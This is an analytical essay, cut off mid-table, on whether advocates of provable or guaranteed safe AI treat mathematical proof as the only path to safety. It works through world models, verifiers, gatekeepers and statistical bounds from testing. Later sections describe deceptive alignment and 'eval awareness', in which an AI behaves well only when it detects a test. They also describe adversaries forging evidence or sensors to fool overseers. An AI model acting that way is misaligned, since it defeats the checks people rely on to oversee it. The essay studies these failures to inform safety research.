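# Whether Advocates of Provable AI Safety Treat It as the Only Path or as a Complement

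## The approach, its four main advocates, and four meanings of "only path"

Provable safety is an approach to AI safety that bases trust in an AI system on a mathematical proof, either that the system will not cause certain harms or that the probability of its causing them is below some limit. Its advocates model their standard on the rigorous safety certification required for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. In contrast, AI companies mostly train a model, test it, fix the problems they find, and release it.

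It is hard to tell from the advocates' own words how far they want proof to replace that testing. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) subtitled *Provably safe systems* "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A year later, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, named a family of such methods guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, and conceded that it "may not be the only route" to quantitative safety guarantees. Either Tegmark and Omohundro had changed their minds within a year or "only" meant different things in the two papers, and telling which requires some idea of what they propose to build.

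### A town, its generators and a gatekeeper

GS AI has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A small power grid shows what each one does, and grids are also a use the advocates have in mind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme on mathematical assurance called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives grid balancing as an example and notes that balancing cost the UK £7 billion over 2022/3.

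Suppose an AI proposes each hour which generators a town should run. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings, including what is uncertain. Here it includes the assumption that the town will draw between 80 and 100 megawatts in the coming hour, though nobody can assign probabilities within that range. It also includes the assumption that each running generator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during the hour, independently of the others. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both uncertainty that comes with probabilities (Bayesian) and uncertainty that comes only with a range (Knightian).

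The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Here it requires the probability of the town running short of power during the hour to be at most 1 in 10,000. This condition concerns the town, not the AI's output. One could check a rule about the output, such as "always run at least two generators", without a world model, but passing that check would not show that the town will have enough power.

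The *verifier* checks a proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes the kind of statement it has to establish roughly like this:

$$\text{for every } C \in I: \quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome when the system runs in } C) \le p$$

The set $I$ contains every starting condition the world model allows. In the town example, $I$ covers every level of demand from 80 to 100 megawatts, and $p$ is 1 in 10,000.

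Now let the AI propose two generators of 60 megawatts each. Together they supply 120, which looks ample. But a single breakdown leaves 60, too little at any demand in the range, and the chance of at least one breakdown could be as high as about 2 in 1,000. That is some twenty times the limit, so the verifier rejects the plan. The AI tries again with three generators of 50 megawatts each. One breakdown now leaves 100, which is enough even at peak demand. A shortage takes two breakdowns in the same hour, and the probability of that is at most

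$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^2 = 3 \text{ in a million},$$

so the plan passes.

A *gatekeeper* is a checker of this kind placed between an untrusted AI and the world. It lets an output through only if the output's proof or risk bound passes. The arithmetic above does not depend on how the AI arrived at its plan or on whether its intentions were good. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if the verifier and the world model together establish that an output is safe, the guarantee holds even when the AI remains a black box.

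ARIA uses "gatekeeper" more broadly, for a whole assembly of AI systems that help to write the world model, search for the proofs and train the controller. In Dalrymple's design, people have to trust only a formally verified proof-checker, plus a world model and a specification that human experts have audited. One variant certifies a controller before deployment. Another checks each action during operation to determine whether a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. A power grid needs a fallback of this kind because an operator who rejects a plan still has to run some generators.

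The town is easy because its model fits in two sentences and "running short of power" can be measured. Neither is true in general. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, with trained black-box simulators near the bottom, models that domain experts have fully audited in the middle, and formally verified abstractions of physics close to the top. They rank specifications in a similar way and acknowledge that the higher levels would be hard to reach. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, someone must first define harm, then model enough of the world to tell which advice would lead to it. Dalrymple's sample specification shows the care this takes. It sets the same limit of 1 in 10,000, but counts only cases where the AI's controller leads to harm to someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing.

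Verification also gets harder. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann warns that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests training a second mathematical object, a certificate, whose existence implies that the grid stays stable. A small program can check the certificate's validity far more easily than anyone could find the certificate.

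### Methods that observe the system

The alternatives to all this, or its companions, are empirical methods, which support a safety claim by observing the system.

An *evaluation* gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, samples its answers, and estimates how often it behaves unsafely. For the grid AI, that might mean replaying a thousand past days and counting the shortages. In *red-teaming*, skilled people or attack programs try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a red-teaming competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products, but add that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

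*Oversight* means that people review what an AI does, increasingly with help from other AI systems, and can correct or stop it, as a control-room engineer could overrule the grid AI. *Monitoring* means continuously watching a deployed system for signs of trouble. *Interpretability* researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. According to Casper and Mindermann, this work can sometimes suggest what a system internally treats as true, which helps to tell a lie from a mistake.

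These methods lack the "for every" in Dalrymple's formula. A thousand replayed days without a shortage are evidence about those days, and applying that evidence to next winter requires assuming that next winter will resemble them. The verifier also makes assumptions, but they are written down in the world model, where an engineer can dispute them.

### The four advocates

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. He traces his involvement in the provable approach to a 2018 lecture called "Intelligible Intelligence", and he also does interpretability research.

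Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, California. He set out an early version of the idea in a 2013 paper on autonomous technology, ten years before he and Tegmark wrote their joint paper.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal, is the best known of the four. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), in which more than 100 experts summarised the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. His technical proposal, Scientist AI, is a system without goals of its own that would estimate what is true and how likely an action is to cause harm.

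David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin (The Next Web, 2024). He then designed Safeguarded AI, to which ARIA committed £59 million over four years. He led the programme for almost three years before handing over to Nora Ammann, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), and remains its technical adviser.

They arrived at the approach separately. In the 2024 paper's acknowledgements, Bengio, Tegmark, Dalrymple and the computer scientist Stuart Russell thank the hosts of the Bletchley summit, the British government's 2023 meeting on AI safety, because they discovered there how similar their agendas were. GS AI is therefore an umbrella term for existing projects, and agreeing on its three components does not commit anyone to a view of what else is worth doing.

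### Four claims in two words

Someone who calls proof the "only path" to safe AI could mean any of these:

- (a) Only proof yields a guarantee.
- (b) Any safe system must include proof.
- (c) Proof alone is enough to make a system safe.
- (d) Other methods deserve little or no effort.

People easily confuse these four meanings. Enthusiasts argue for (a) and conclude (b). Critics mistake (a) for (c) or (d) and point out that proofs about the real world rest on assumptions, which no advocate denies.

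Claim (a) is by far the most modest. It is true by definition if a guarantee is a proof, or a proved bound on the probability of harm, that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" a little more loosely, to include some estimates that only approach a true bound as computing time grows, and (a) would need an argument under that usage. The claim is still useful because it separates a guarantee from *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system is safe. Assurance comes in degrees and can rest on proof, tests or both.

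Claim (a) is so modest that it implies very little. Suppose one town, Westville, runs its grid AI for thirty years with only testing and an attentive control room, and never has a shortage. Another town, Eastville, adopts the three-generator plan with its bound of 3 in a million. One January an ice storm knocks out all three generators at once, and the town loses power. Eastville's proof is correct, but its world model wrongly assumed that breakdowns were independent. Someone could have found the error in an afternoon with the old weather records.

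Only Eastville had a guarantee, as (a) requires. Westville was safe without any proof, so (b) is false in this story. Eastville had a proof and lost its power anyway, so (c) is false. And (d) is false because the most useful thing Eastville's engineers could have done was look at some data. Since (a) can be true while the other three are false, it implies none of them.

Westville may have been lucky, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world with AGI that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. But a system that is safe by luck is enough to refute (b) as it stands. To rescue the claim, an advocate needs another premise, for instance that something will look for the flaw and find it. That is a reasonable fear if the threat is a superhuman opponent, but an odd one if the threat is the weather. Alternatively, the advocate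 can retreat to saying that nobody should *trust* a system without proof. That weaker claim depends on how much assurance the situation calls for, and a town choosing generators may settle for less than a laboratory that is about to switch on a system more intelligent than its staff.

Claim (c) needs a different added assumption, that the world model and the specification are right, and a proof that starts from this assumption cannot establish it. Claim (d) is more about money and time than about logic, and it does not follow even from (c). If the proof will take ten years and the AI will be deployed next winter, the AI still needs to be tested.

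The two quotations are compatible. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", which is (a). The subtitle does not mention a guarantee and reads like (b), and in the body of the paper they argue for a hedged version of (b), that provable safety is "likely the only way to avoid existential risk". They do not assert (d); they consider passing evaluations necessary but not sufficient for safety.

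The 2024 concession is narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their three-component design is not the only way to prove safety, which does not contradict (a). The other route they have in mind is to extract an interpretable policy, meaning a readable set of rules for choosing actions, from a black-box system and then prove safety guarantees about those rules directly, with no separate world model. The two papers do not disagree about (d) either. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding tests and proofs side by side, which is inconsistent with (d).

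## The argument that only mathematical proof can control a superhuman AI

In section 8 of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro defend the strong claim that any safe system must include proof. The argument takes about a page of ordinary prose. In numbered steps it runs like this:

1. Every computer, however large, has a finite number of states.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. So if some safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
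3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
4. So people need technology for which a safety proof exists.
5. A proof might exist without anyone having written it down or checked it. People would then have to go by belief or evidence, and an adversary can easily manipulate both.
6. So people need the proof itself, and building on provable safety is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

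They think this justifies great expense. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

Steps 1 to 4 concern whether a proof exists, and steps 5 and 6 concern whether anyone has it. Mathematically, the argument depends most on step 2. In logic, a *model* is any imaginable world in which a given list of axioms is true, not a trained AI. Take two axioms: every generator in the town burns gas, and Unit 3 is a generator in the town. In every world where both hold, Unit 3 burns gas, and anyone can derive that in one line. Unit 3 is more than ten years old in some of those worlds but not in others, so no derivation from the two axioms can establish whether it is.

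Gödel proved that in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some", a statement holds in every world that satisfies the axioms exactly when a finite proof leads from the axioms to the statement. This was the main theorem of his 1929 dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. So if a statement has no proof, it fails in at least one world that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro treat that world as a way to violate the safety property.

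### Five wordings of the conclusion

The paper states its conclusion in at least two more ways besides the three quoted earlier. The table matches all five to the four meanings of "only path": (a) only proof yields a guarantee, (b) any safe system must include proof, (c) proof alone is enough, and (d) other methods deserve little or no effort.

| Place in the paper | Wording | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
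| Subtitle | "the only path to controllable AGI" | (b), with no hedge |
| Abstract | "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" | (a) |
| Section 4 | "appears to be the only hope for a guaranteed solution" | (a), for one design |
| Start of section 8 | "likely the only way to avoid existential risk" | (b), hedged |
| End of section 8 | "may be the only guaranteed solution to the control problem" | (a), for one design |

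Section 8 begins with a claim about survival but ends with a weaker one about guarantees. The six steps have to establish far more to support the first claim than the second.

The hedges "appears" and "may" are appropriate in (a), even if a guarantee simply is a proof or a proved bound, because both sentences are about a particular design and some other design might deliver guarantees too. In this design, every deployed AGI is *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof of its own compliance. In section 4 the design also includes hardware that checks such proofs and runs only code that has them.

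Tegmark and Omohundro come close to (c) when they write that this design could eliminate misuse. Elsewhere in the paper they rule (c) out, warning that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

Their concessions to other methods are evidence against (d). They call alignment training, which adjusts a neural network to behave more in line with human preferences, "valuable" but "inadequate for human safety". They cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that a model remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts if training reduces unwanted behaviour without eliminating it. They add that careful laboratories cannot solve the problem alone, because others can run and alter openly available models. One of Meta's models leaked within a week of its release to academics.

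Tegmark and Omohundro call passing evaluations necessary but not sufficient for safety, which concedes less than it seems to. Their claim means only that every safe system would pass the tests, whether or not anyone ran them. This commits them to treating a failed test as decisive, and they do accept that evaluations can prove the presence of problems. It does not commit them to any view of how much confidence a passed test should add.

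### A switch small enough to check completely

Step 2 works perfectly on a small enough machine. Suppose a hospital can draw power from the mains or from its own generator, each through its own breaker. A closed breaker lets current flow. If both breakers are closed, the generator can push current into the street and electrocute a line worker who believes the line is dead. The safety property is that both are never closed at the same time.

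Three yes-or-no facts describe the system: whether the mains has power, whether the mains breaker is closed, and whether the generator breaker is closed. That makes 2³ = 8 states. Two of them are unsafe, and here are the other six, with what the controller does in each:

| Mains power | Mains breaker | Generator breaker | Controller's move | Breakers closed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | closed | open | none | mains only |
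| off | closed | open | opens mains breaker | neither |
| off | open | open | closes generator breaker | generator only |
| off | open | closed | none | generator only |
| on | open | closed | opens generator breaker | neither |
| on | open | open | closes mains breaker | mains only |

The hospital starts in the state shown in the top row. The mains may fail or come back at any moment, but the last column never contains "both", so the next state is always one of these six. This is a complete proof, and it doesn't use Gödel's work.

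Suppose an engineer rewrites the controller to close the generator breaker as soon as the power fails, without opening the mains breaker first. The second row of the table then leads to both breakers being closed, so the property can no longer be proved. An attacker could violate it by cutting the hospital's mains supply, and even a human could work that out from the table. For this switch, the property has no proof exactly when there is a way to violate it.

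### A proof that exists but nobody can find

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so a system with $n$ such facts has $2^n$ states. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this the state explosion problem and write that much of the research on automatic checking over the previous thirty years had gone into it. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the examples of a circuit with 10 memory bits, which has 1,024 states and is easy to check, and a program with three 32-bit integers, which has $2^{96}$ states, or more than $10^{28}$. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to check them all. A chatbot has far more possible inputs, about $10^{4,699}$ for prompts of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), each from a vocabulary of 50,000.

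The completeness theorem does not help here because it establishes only that a proof exists. A table with $2^{96}$ rows is a valid proof, but it is too long for anyone to write down.

A proof can be easier than the number of states suggests, though, because it need not list them all. A thousand hospitals, each with its own copy of the switch, have about $10^{778}$ safe combinations of states, yet the six rows above plus the sentence "the others are the same" prove all thousand safe. Verification programs exploit such regularities. According to *Symbolic model checking*, part of a tutorial for a checker called SMV, these programs need only consider states that the system can reach from its starting state, and SMV also uses a special data structure to handle large numbers of them. Engineers have used methods like these to check systems with $10^{120}$ reachable states, although the effort still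 tends to grow very fast as the system grows.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and they propose using AI to break the search into smaller ones. In their simplified arithmetic, finding one proof of length $2n$ means searching about $2^{2n}$ candidates, while finding two proofs of length $n$ means searching only $2^n + 2^n$. With $n = 20$, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. The saving depends on whether the system divides into parts that can be verified separately, as well-written software often does. They concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, so they expect the powerful AI systems that are eventually deployed to be mostly ordinary code, with neural networks used to discover the algorithms.

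In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that an algorithm can always decide in principle whether a safety property holds for one fixed finite system, but that the computation is intractable in the worst case. He also argues that no algorithm can decide this for all finite systems at once, even in principle. He concludes that a system general enough to count as AGI cannot be certified to remain safe through its own future modifications.

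That conclusion rules out a verifier that works on every AI, but Tegmark and Omohundro need only one that works on systems built to be easy to verify. Omohundro gave an example of how to build such a system on the forum LessWrong in 2024. Nobody can usefully predict how long a program will take to solve certain hard search problems, but an engineer can put a time limit on the search and add a safe fallback for when it runs out. That program has a provable time bound. Gumbau Mezquita himself treats restrictions like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The disagreement is then about whether systems restricted in this way would still be useful enough to compete with unverified AI, which no theorem settles.

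AI has also made proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a large collection of computer-checked mathematics, and that a Meta system proved 82.6% two years later.

State explosion also hinders the attacker, which weakens step 3. An attacker could break 128-bit encryption by guessing the key, so a violation certainly exists, but guessing takes around $10^{38}$ attempts. Step 3 requires a flaw that the AGI can find, and step 2 shows only that one exists. Tegmark and Omohundro write only that the AGI "may well" find one. Their own design relies on cryptographic keys and signatures, so they already accept some flaws as harmless because nobody can find them in practice.

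### A violation in some other world

Even with unlimited computing power, it can be impossible to prove that a safe system is safe. If an engineer writes the rules of the hospital's original, safe controller as axioms but forgets to include the starting state, the axioms allow a world in which an electrician installed the switch with both breakers closed. The safety property fails in that world, so it can't be proved from those axioms. Yet the real switch started with its generator breaker open and will never close both. Tegmark and Omohundro's "there must be a way to violate it" is true only in the sense that the completeness theorem supports, which is that the property fails in some world the axioms allow. That world need not be the actual hospital.

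Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem is similar. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that formal systems broad enough for all known methods of mathematical proof can prove every logically valid formula, but not every formula that is true in the interpretation their users intend. Here, the real hospital is the intended interpretation, and the hospital with the careless electrician is an unintended one.

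The engineer can repair the omission by adding the starting state as an axiom. For a single finite machine, such a repair always works in principle, because one first-order sentence, perhaps an enormous one, can describe the machine completely. Every truth about the machine that first-order logic can express then has a proof. Step 1, about finitely many states, therefore helps the argument, but only for claims about the machine. Step 6 is about human survival, which also depends on people, weather and viruses, and nobody has a complete description of those.

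Finiteness creates another difficulty, because the completeness theorem covers infinite worlds as well as finite ones. For example, the axioms for a network of controllers might require that one of any two controllers outranks the other and that rank never runs in a circle. Every finite network that satisfies these axioms has a controller at the top, but an endless ladder of ranks also satisfies them and has no top. So "some controller is at the top" has no first-order proof from these axioms, although it is true in every finite network. Setting a maximum number of controllers makes the statement provable. No such repair works for every case, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite world. Gumbau Mezquita bases his result about finite systems on this theorem.

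Soon after the paper appeared, McCluskey (2023), a reviewer sympathetic to the approach, raised a related objection in *Provably Safe AI*, writing that section 8 "goes a bit too far". He thought it reasonable to infer that a system is unsafe from the lack of a proof if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and search for proofs with unlimited computing power. But he expected people to ask either for more than they need, in which case a missing proof does not show that the system is dangerous, or for too little, in which case a system with a proof can still do harm. He still gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk, provided the world coordinated to require it.

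### "Not optional"

Omohundro restated the argument in that 2024 LessWrong discussion, in a comment on a post arguing that formal verification would not deliver strong guarantees against the main AI threats. He complained that readers had the implication backwards. He and Tegmark were saying that if a system really guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of it exists, not that formal methods could secure any property one might wish for. He added that making the proof explicit has many benefits "if it is practical". He called the general approach "not optional" because, by Gödel's completeness theorem, there is a proof of any safety property that "actually holds" for a system.

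This does not close either gap on its own. The condition "if it is practical" leaves open that a proof can exist and be out of reach. The phrase "actually holds" obscures the difference between the real system and the worlds that the axioms allow. Gödel's theorem guarantees that a proof exists for whatever holds in all of those worlds. A property that holds only in the real one may have no proof until somebody adds the right axioms. Omohundro acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion that people can add any beliefs they like as axioms, and that a false one can undo every guarantee that depends on it.

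He also wrote that complex systems are "very unlikely to be accidentally safe". If so, almost every safe system had a designer with some argument for its safety, and turning that argument into a formal proof should be manageable. He estimated that the formal text would be roughly 4 to 10 times as long as the informal one. This is a good answer to the worry that proofs may be too long to find, at least for software that people wrote on purpose. It helps little with a trained neural network, whose builders usually have no such argument. Tegmark and Omohundro would first have to convert the network's knowledge into code, and they admit that this might require an AI already at AGI level.

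Omohundro also offered a rule that does not depend on a theorem: anyone who cannot put provable bounds on a system's safety has "no business exposing the public" to it. Medicine already works somewhat like this, as the 2023 paper points out. A regulator can refuse to license an untested drug without claiming that it is poisonous. As a rule about deployment, the demand for proof holds up despite both gaps, because it treats a missing proof as a reason to wait and not as a sign of a hidden flaw. But it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so someone could favour licensing an AI on weaker evidence without making a mistake in logic.

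The rule is also hard to follow strictly. McCluskey's first reaction to the paper was that its plan would prevent anyone from training new AIs on high-end chips. Training a neural network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, and the hardware in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan runs only proven code. He suggested proving instead that information about the network can leave the training run only through the process that checks its safety. He thought he couldn't produce that proof himself, but that a future AI perhaps could.

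### Evidence that an adversary can forge

Steps 5 and 6 rest on a claim about trust and do not depend on Gödel. A clever enough AI might persuade its overseers that it is safe, or behave well whenever they test it, but it cannot prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof-checker of about 300 lines of Python that handles proofs in all of standard mathematics. People can read a program that short and then accept the proofs it verifies, even from an AI they do not trust, and no evaluation has a comparable feature.

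The protection covers the reasoning from the axioms but not the axioms. The hospital's controller relies on a sensor to detect whether the mains breaker is open. If an attacker welds that breaker shut and makes the sensor read "open", the controller will close the generator breaker while the mains breaker is still closed, even though every line of the proof is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among their unsolved problems. They propose comparing several sensors with one another, aiming for "extremely high confidence" in the readings. That confidence would rest partly on evidence, which is easy to manipulate according to step 5.

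So people still have to rely on evidence when they have a proof, but an adversary has less of it to forge. An attacker who wants to electrocute the line worker now has to tamper with a breaker or a sensor, because persuading the hospital's engineers to trust a bad controller will no longer work.

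## What the 2024 joint paper denies to testing and what it grants

All four advocates signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In its abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues say they will argue for "the necessity of this approach" and "the inadequacy of the main alternative approaches". That sounds like claim (b), that any safe system must include proof. But in the discussion near the end, they recommend a portfolio of approaches that includes GS AI, and they admit that proofs about interpretable policies might be another route. Much of their case against testing is in section 2.3, where their claims are more cautious than in the abstract.

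Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of formal verification, declined an offer to co-author the paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims and thought it "overly dismissive of other approaches". He still strongly supported the research as part of a diverse portfolio.

### What a million clean miles show

Red-teamers can show that a system is dangerous with a single successful attack, and the developer then knows what to fix. If they fail, they have shown only that they found no flaw in the time they had. Dalrymple argues similarly in his ARIA thesis that an unsafe answer in an evaluation reveals a problem, but a clean result gives "very little confidence" about prompts unlike those in the test. He adds that users build programs that call a model repeatedly in complicated ways, which greatly expands the range of conditions that an evaluation leaves unchecked.

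For one kind of test, it is possible to calculate how much confidence a clean result gives. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without an accident. Treat each mile as a separate trial with the same unknown probability $p$ of an accident. The chance of $n$ clean miles in a row is then $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies

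$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Cook (2010) derives this "rule of three" the same way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that a complication has never happened.

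If $n$ is one million, the bound is about three accidents per million miles. The record can't support a claim of zero accidents, or even of one per million miles, because a car that averages one accident per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

The 95% means that a car that averages more than three accidents per million miles would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. If 20 companies each test a car that averages exactly three, about one of them will get a clean record by luck. A buyer who sees only that company's advertising should be less than 95% confident.

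How much assurance this gives depends on the harm. Three scraped bumpers per million miles may be fine. But if the standard is one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate for human drivers, showing that the cars meet it would take 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. The specification for the town's power grid is easier to test. It allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shortage in any hour. About three and a half years, or 30,000 hours, without a shortage would support that figure. Matching the verifier's bound of 3 in a million would take a million hours without a shortage, or 114 years.

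The method is nearly useless for a catastrophe that can happen only once. With $n = 1$, the equation gives $p = 0.95$. If a laboratory switched on a superhuman AI once and nothing went wrong, that result alone would show, at the usual level of confidence, only that the chance of disaster had been below 95%.

All these figures assume independent trials and a constant probability, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists as requirements of the rule. Real trials often violate these requirements. For example, the 168 hours of a freezing week are not independent trials of a power grid, because whatever causes a shortage on Monday may well cause one on Tuesday. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise treat the car's record as good evidence only if conditions stay the same. Advocates of proof accept the result when conditions do stay the same. Omohundro wrote on LessWrong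 that testing can give "actual probabilistic bounds" in non-critical and non-adversarial settings.

### Getting more out of the same tests

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest ways to strengthen bounds that come from testing: fault trees, interpretability and generalisation theory.

Engineers draw a fault tree by tracing an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss the person. A hundred thousand clean trials of each sensor bound its miss rate at 3 in 100,000. If the two fail independently, they both miss the same pedestrian at most about 9 times in 10 billion encounters. The confidence in this figure is about 90%, since either bound could be wrong. Establishing the same figure by testing the whole car would take more than 3 billion clean encounters.

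The saving is enormous, but it depends on the sensors failing independently. Wet snow can cover both sensors at once, just as the ice storm knocked out all three of Eastville's generators. An engineer who draws a fault tree has in effect started to write a world model, and it can go wrong in the same way.

Interpretability could help show whether the tests cover the cases that matter. Suppose a network recognises pedestrians partly by the painted crossing under their feet. A million miles without an accident on streets where people use the crossings would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a child who steps out between parked cars. A researcher who found this dependence would know which tests to run next. Ruling it out would give the researcher some reason to apply the old results to new streets.

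Generalisation theory is the mathematics of how well a system's performance on examples it has seen predicts its performance on new ones. In one of its simplest results, developers choose a controller from $N$ candidates because it made no mistakes in $n$ trials. With 95% confidence, its failure rate under the same conditions is at most

$$\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{n}$$

Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, a single candidate gives the rule of three again. If engineers try 1,000 versions of the car's software on the same million miles and keep one with a clean record, the bound rises from 3 per million to about 10 per million, because with more versions, one is more likely to pass by luck. This matters for AI companies, which test a model, fix it and retest it, often on the same questions.

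Training a neural network means choosing among vastly more candidates. Even a toy network with a million on-off settings has $2^{1,000,000}$ possible versions. If the version that training picks makes no mistakes on a million training examples, the formula guarantees only that it will fail on at most 69% of new ones. Trained networks usually do far better, and the formula can't explain why. A better theory might prove a tighter bound that accounts for some of this success, but such a theory does not seem close. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Irving explains why the theoretical understanding of machine learning is still fragile, even as models surpass experts on critical security tasks.

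### Icy roads and recognised tests

Even with these improvements, Dalrymple and colleagues expect more capable systems to need a model-based approach, partly because the inputs will change. Developers will give these systems tasks that nobody has a record of, and the systems will alter their own surroundings. If the town's grid AI also sets electricity prices, people will charge their cars at different hours, and past demand will become a poor guide to future demand.

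An engineer can use a world model to work out what happens in conditions that nobody has tested. For example, a car that has driven only on dry roads in Arizona needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h once the brakes are on, assuming a typical coefficient of friction of 0.7. On ice the coefficient might be 0.1, and basic mechanics then gives a stopping distance of about 98 metres, which the Arizona driving data would not reveal. This prediction depends on the model including ice.

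Attackers can change the inputs on purpose. Suppose a pattern of stickers makes the car misread a stop sign, and the pattern occurs by accident once in a trillion miles. Such a rare pattern barely affects the average accident rate, and the bound from a million clean miles remains correct. But someone who knows the pattern can put it on every stop sign in town. Dalrymple and colleagues write that in adversarial settings, empirical evaluations are "likely to be inadequate", since an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

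A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only then, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more good results. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this behaviour into the software, but Dalrymple and colleagues worry about an AI that picks up on features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. Researchers call this deceptive alignment when the AI does it in pursuit of its own goals. Irving discusses "eval awareness", the recognition of tests, among the reasons why current safety techniques may not deliver high reliability.

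A gatekeeper is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks each plan the AI proposes before it is carried out, and does not need to predict the AI's behaviour from its past behaviour. Behaving well in tests would not get a bad plan approved, though the AI could still exploit a mistake in the world model.

This part of the paper uses milder wording than the abstract. Evaluations are "likely" to be inadequate in adversarial settings, and it is "challenging" for an empirical approach to rule out deceptive alignment. These judgements concern certain kinds of system and opponent, and the million-mile example implies that testing does give some assurance about an ordinary car on familiar roads. In his ARIA thesis, Dalrymple goes further, writing that current techniques "cannot be relied upon to ensure safety, even in combination". His phrase "very little confidence" fits evaluations with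 hand-picked questions and users who are trying to cause trouble. It is too harsh for a test whose questions are a random sample of ordinary use, where the rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate as long as that use stays the same.

### From proofs to estimates

The standard that testing fails to meet is lower than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's 17 authors, explains this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic, Andrew Dickson, had written that most advocates expected proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI in the physical world. He had some grounds for this, because Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability in their 2023 paper until they list their unsolved problems. Ammann replies that Dickson overlooks everything between certainty and a mere estimate.

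She describes three types of result. A yes-or-no proof establishes that something never happens, such as two subsystems operating at the same time, as with the hospital's two breakers. A *sound bound* establishes that a probability is no higher than some number, such as a 1% chance that a component gets warmer than 15°C. The number may be too high, but it can't be too low if the world model is right. A *convergence proof* establishes only that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran for long enough, so any number it has produced so far could be wrong.

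Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods in numbered levels, starting at level 0 for methods with no quantitative guarantee. Ammann places convergent estimates at levels 6 and 7 and sound bounds at levels 8 and 9. The table combines her account with the range ARIA chose to fund.

| Kind of result | What it establishes if the world model is right | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | The harm cannot happen | Guaranteed |
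| Sound bound (levels 8 and 9) | The probability of harm is no higher than the stated number | Guaranteed |
| Convergent estimate with adversarial training (level 7) | With unlimited computation the estimate becomes a correct bound, and a search for its errors makes large ones less likely before then | Borderline, but within ARIA's range |
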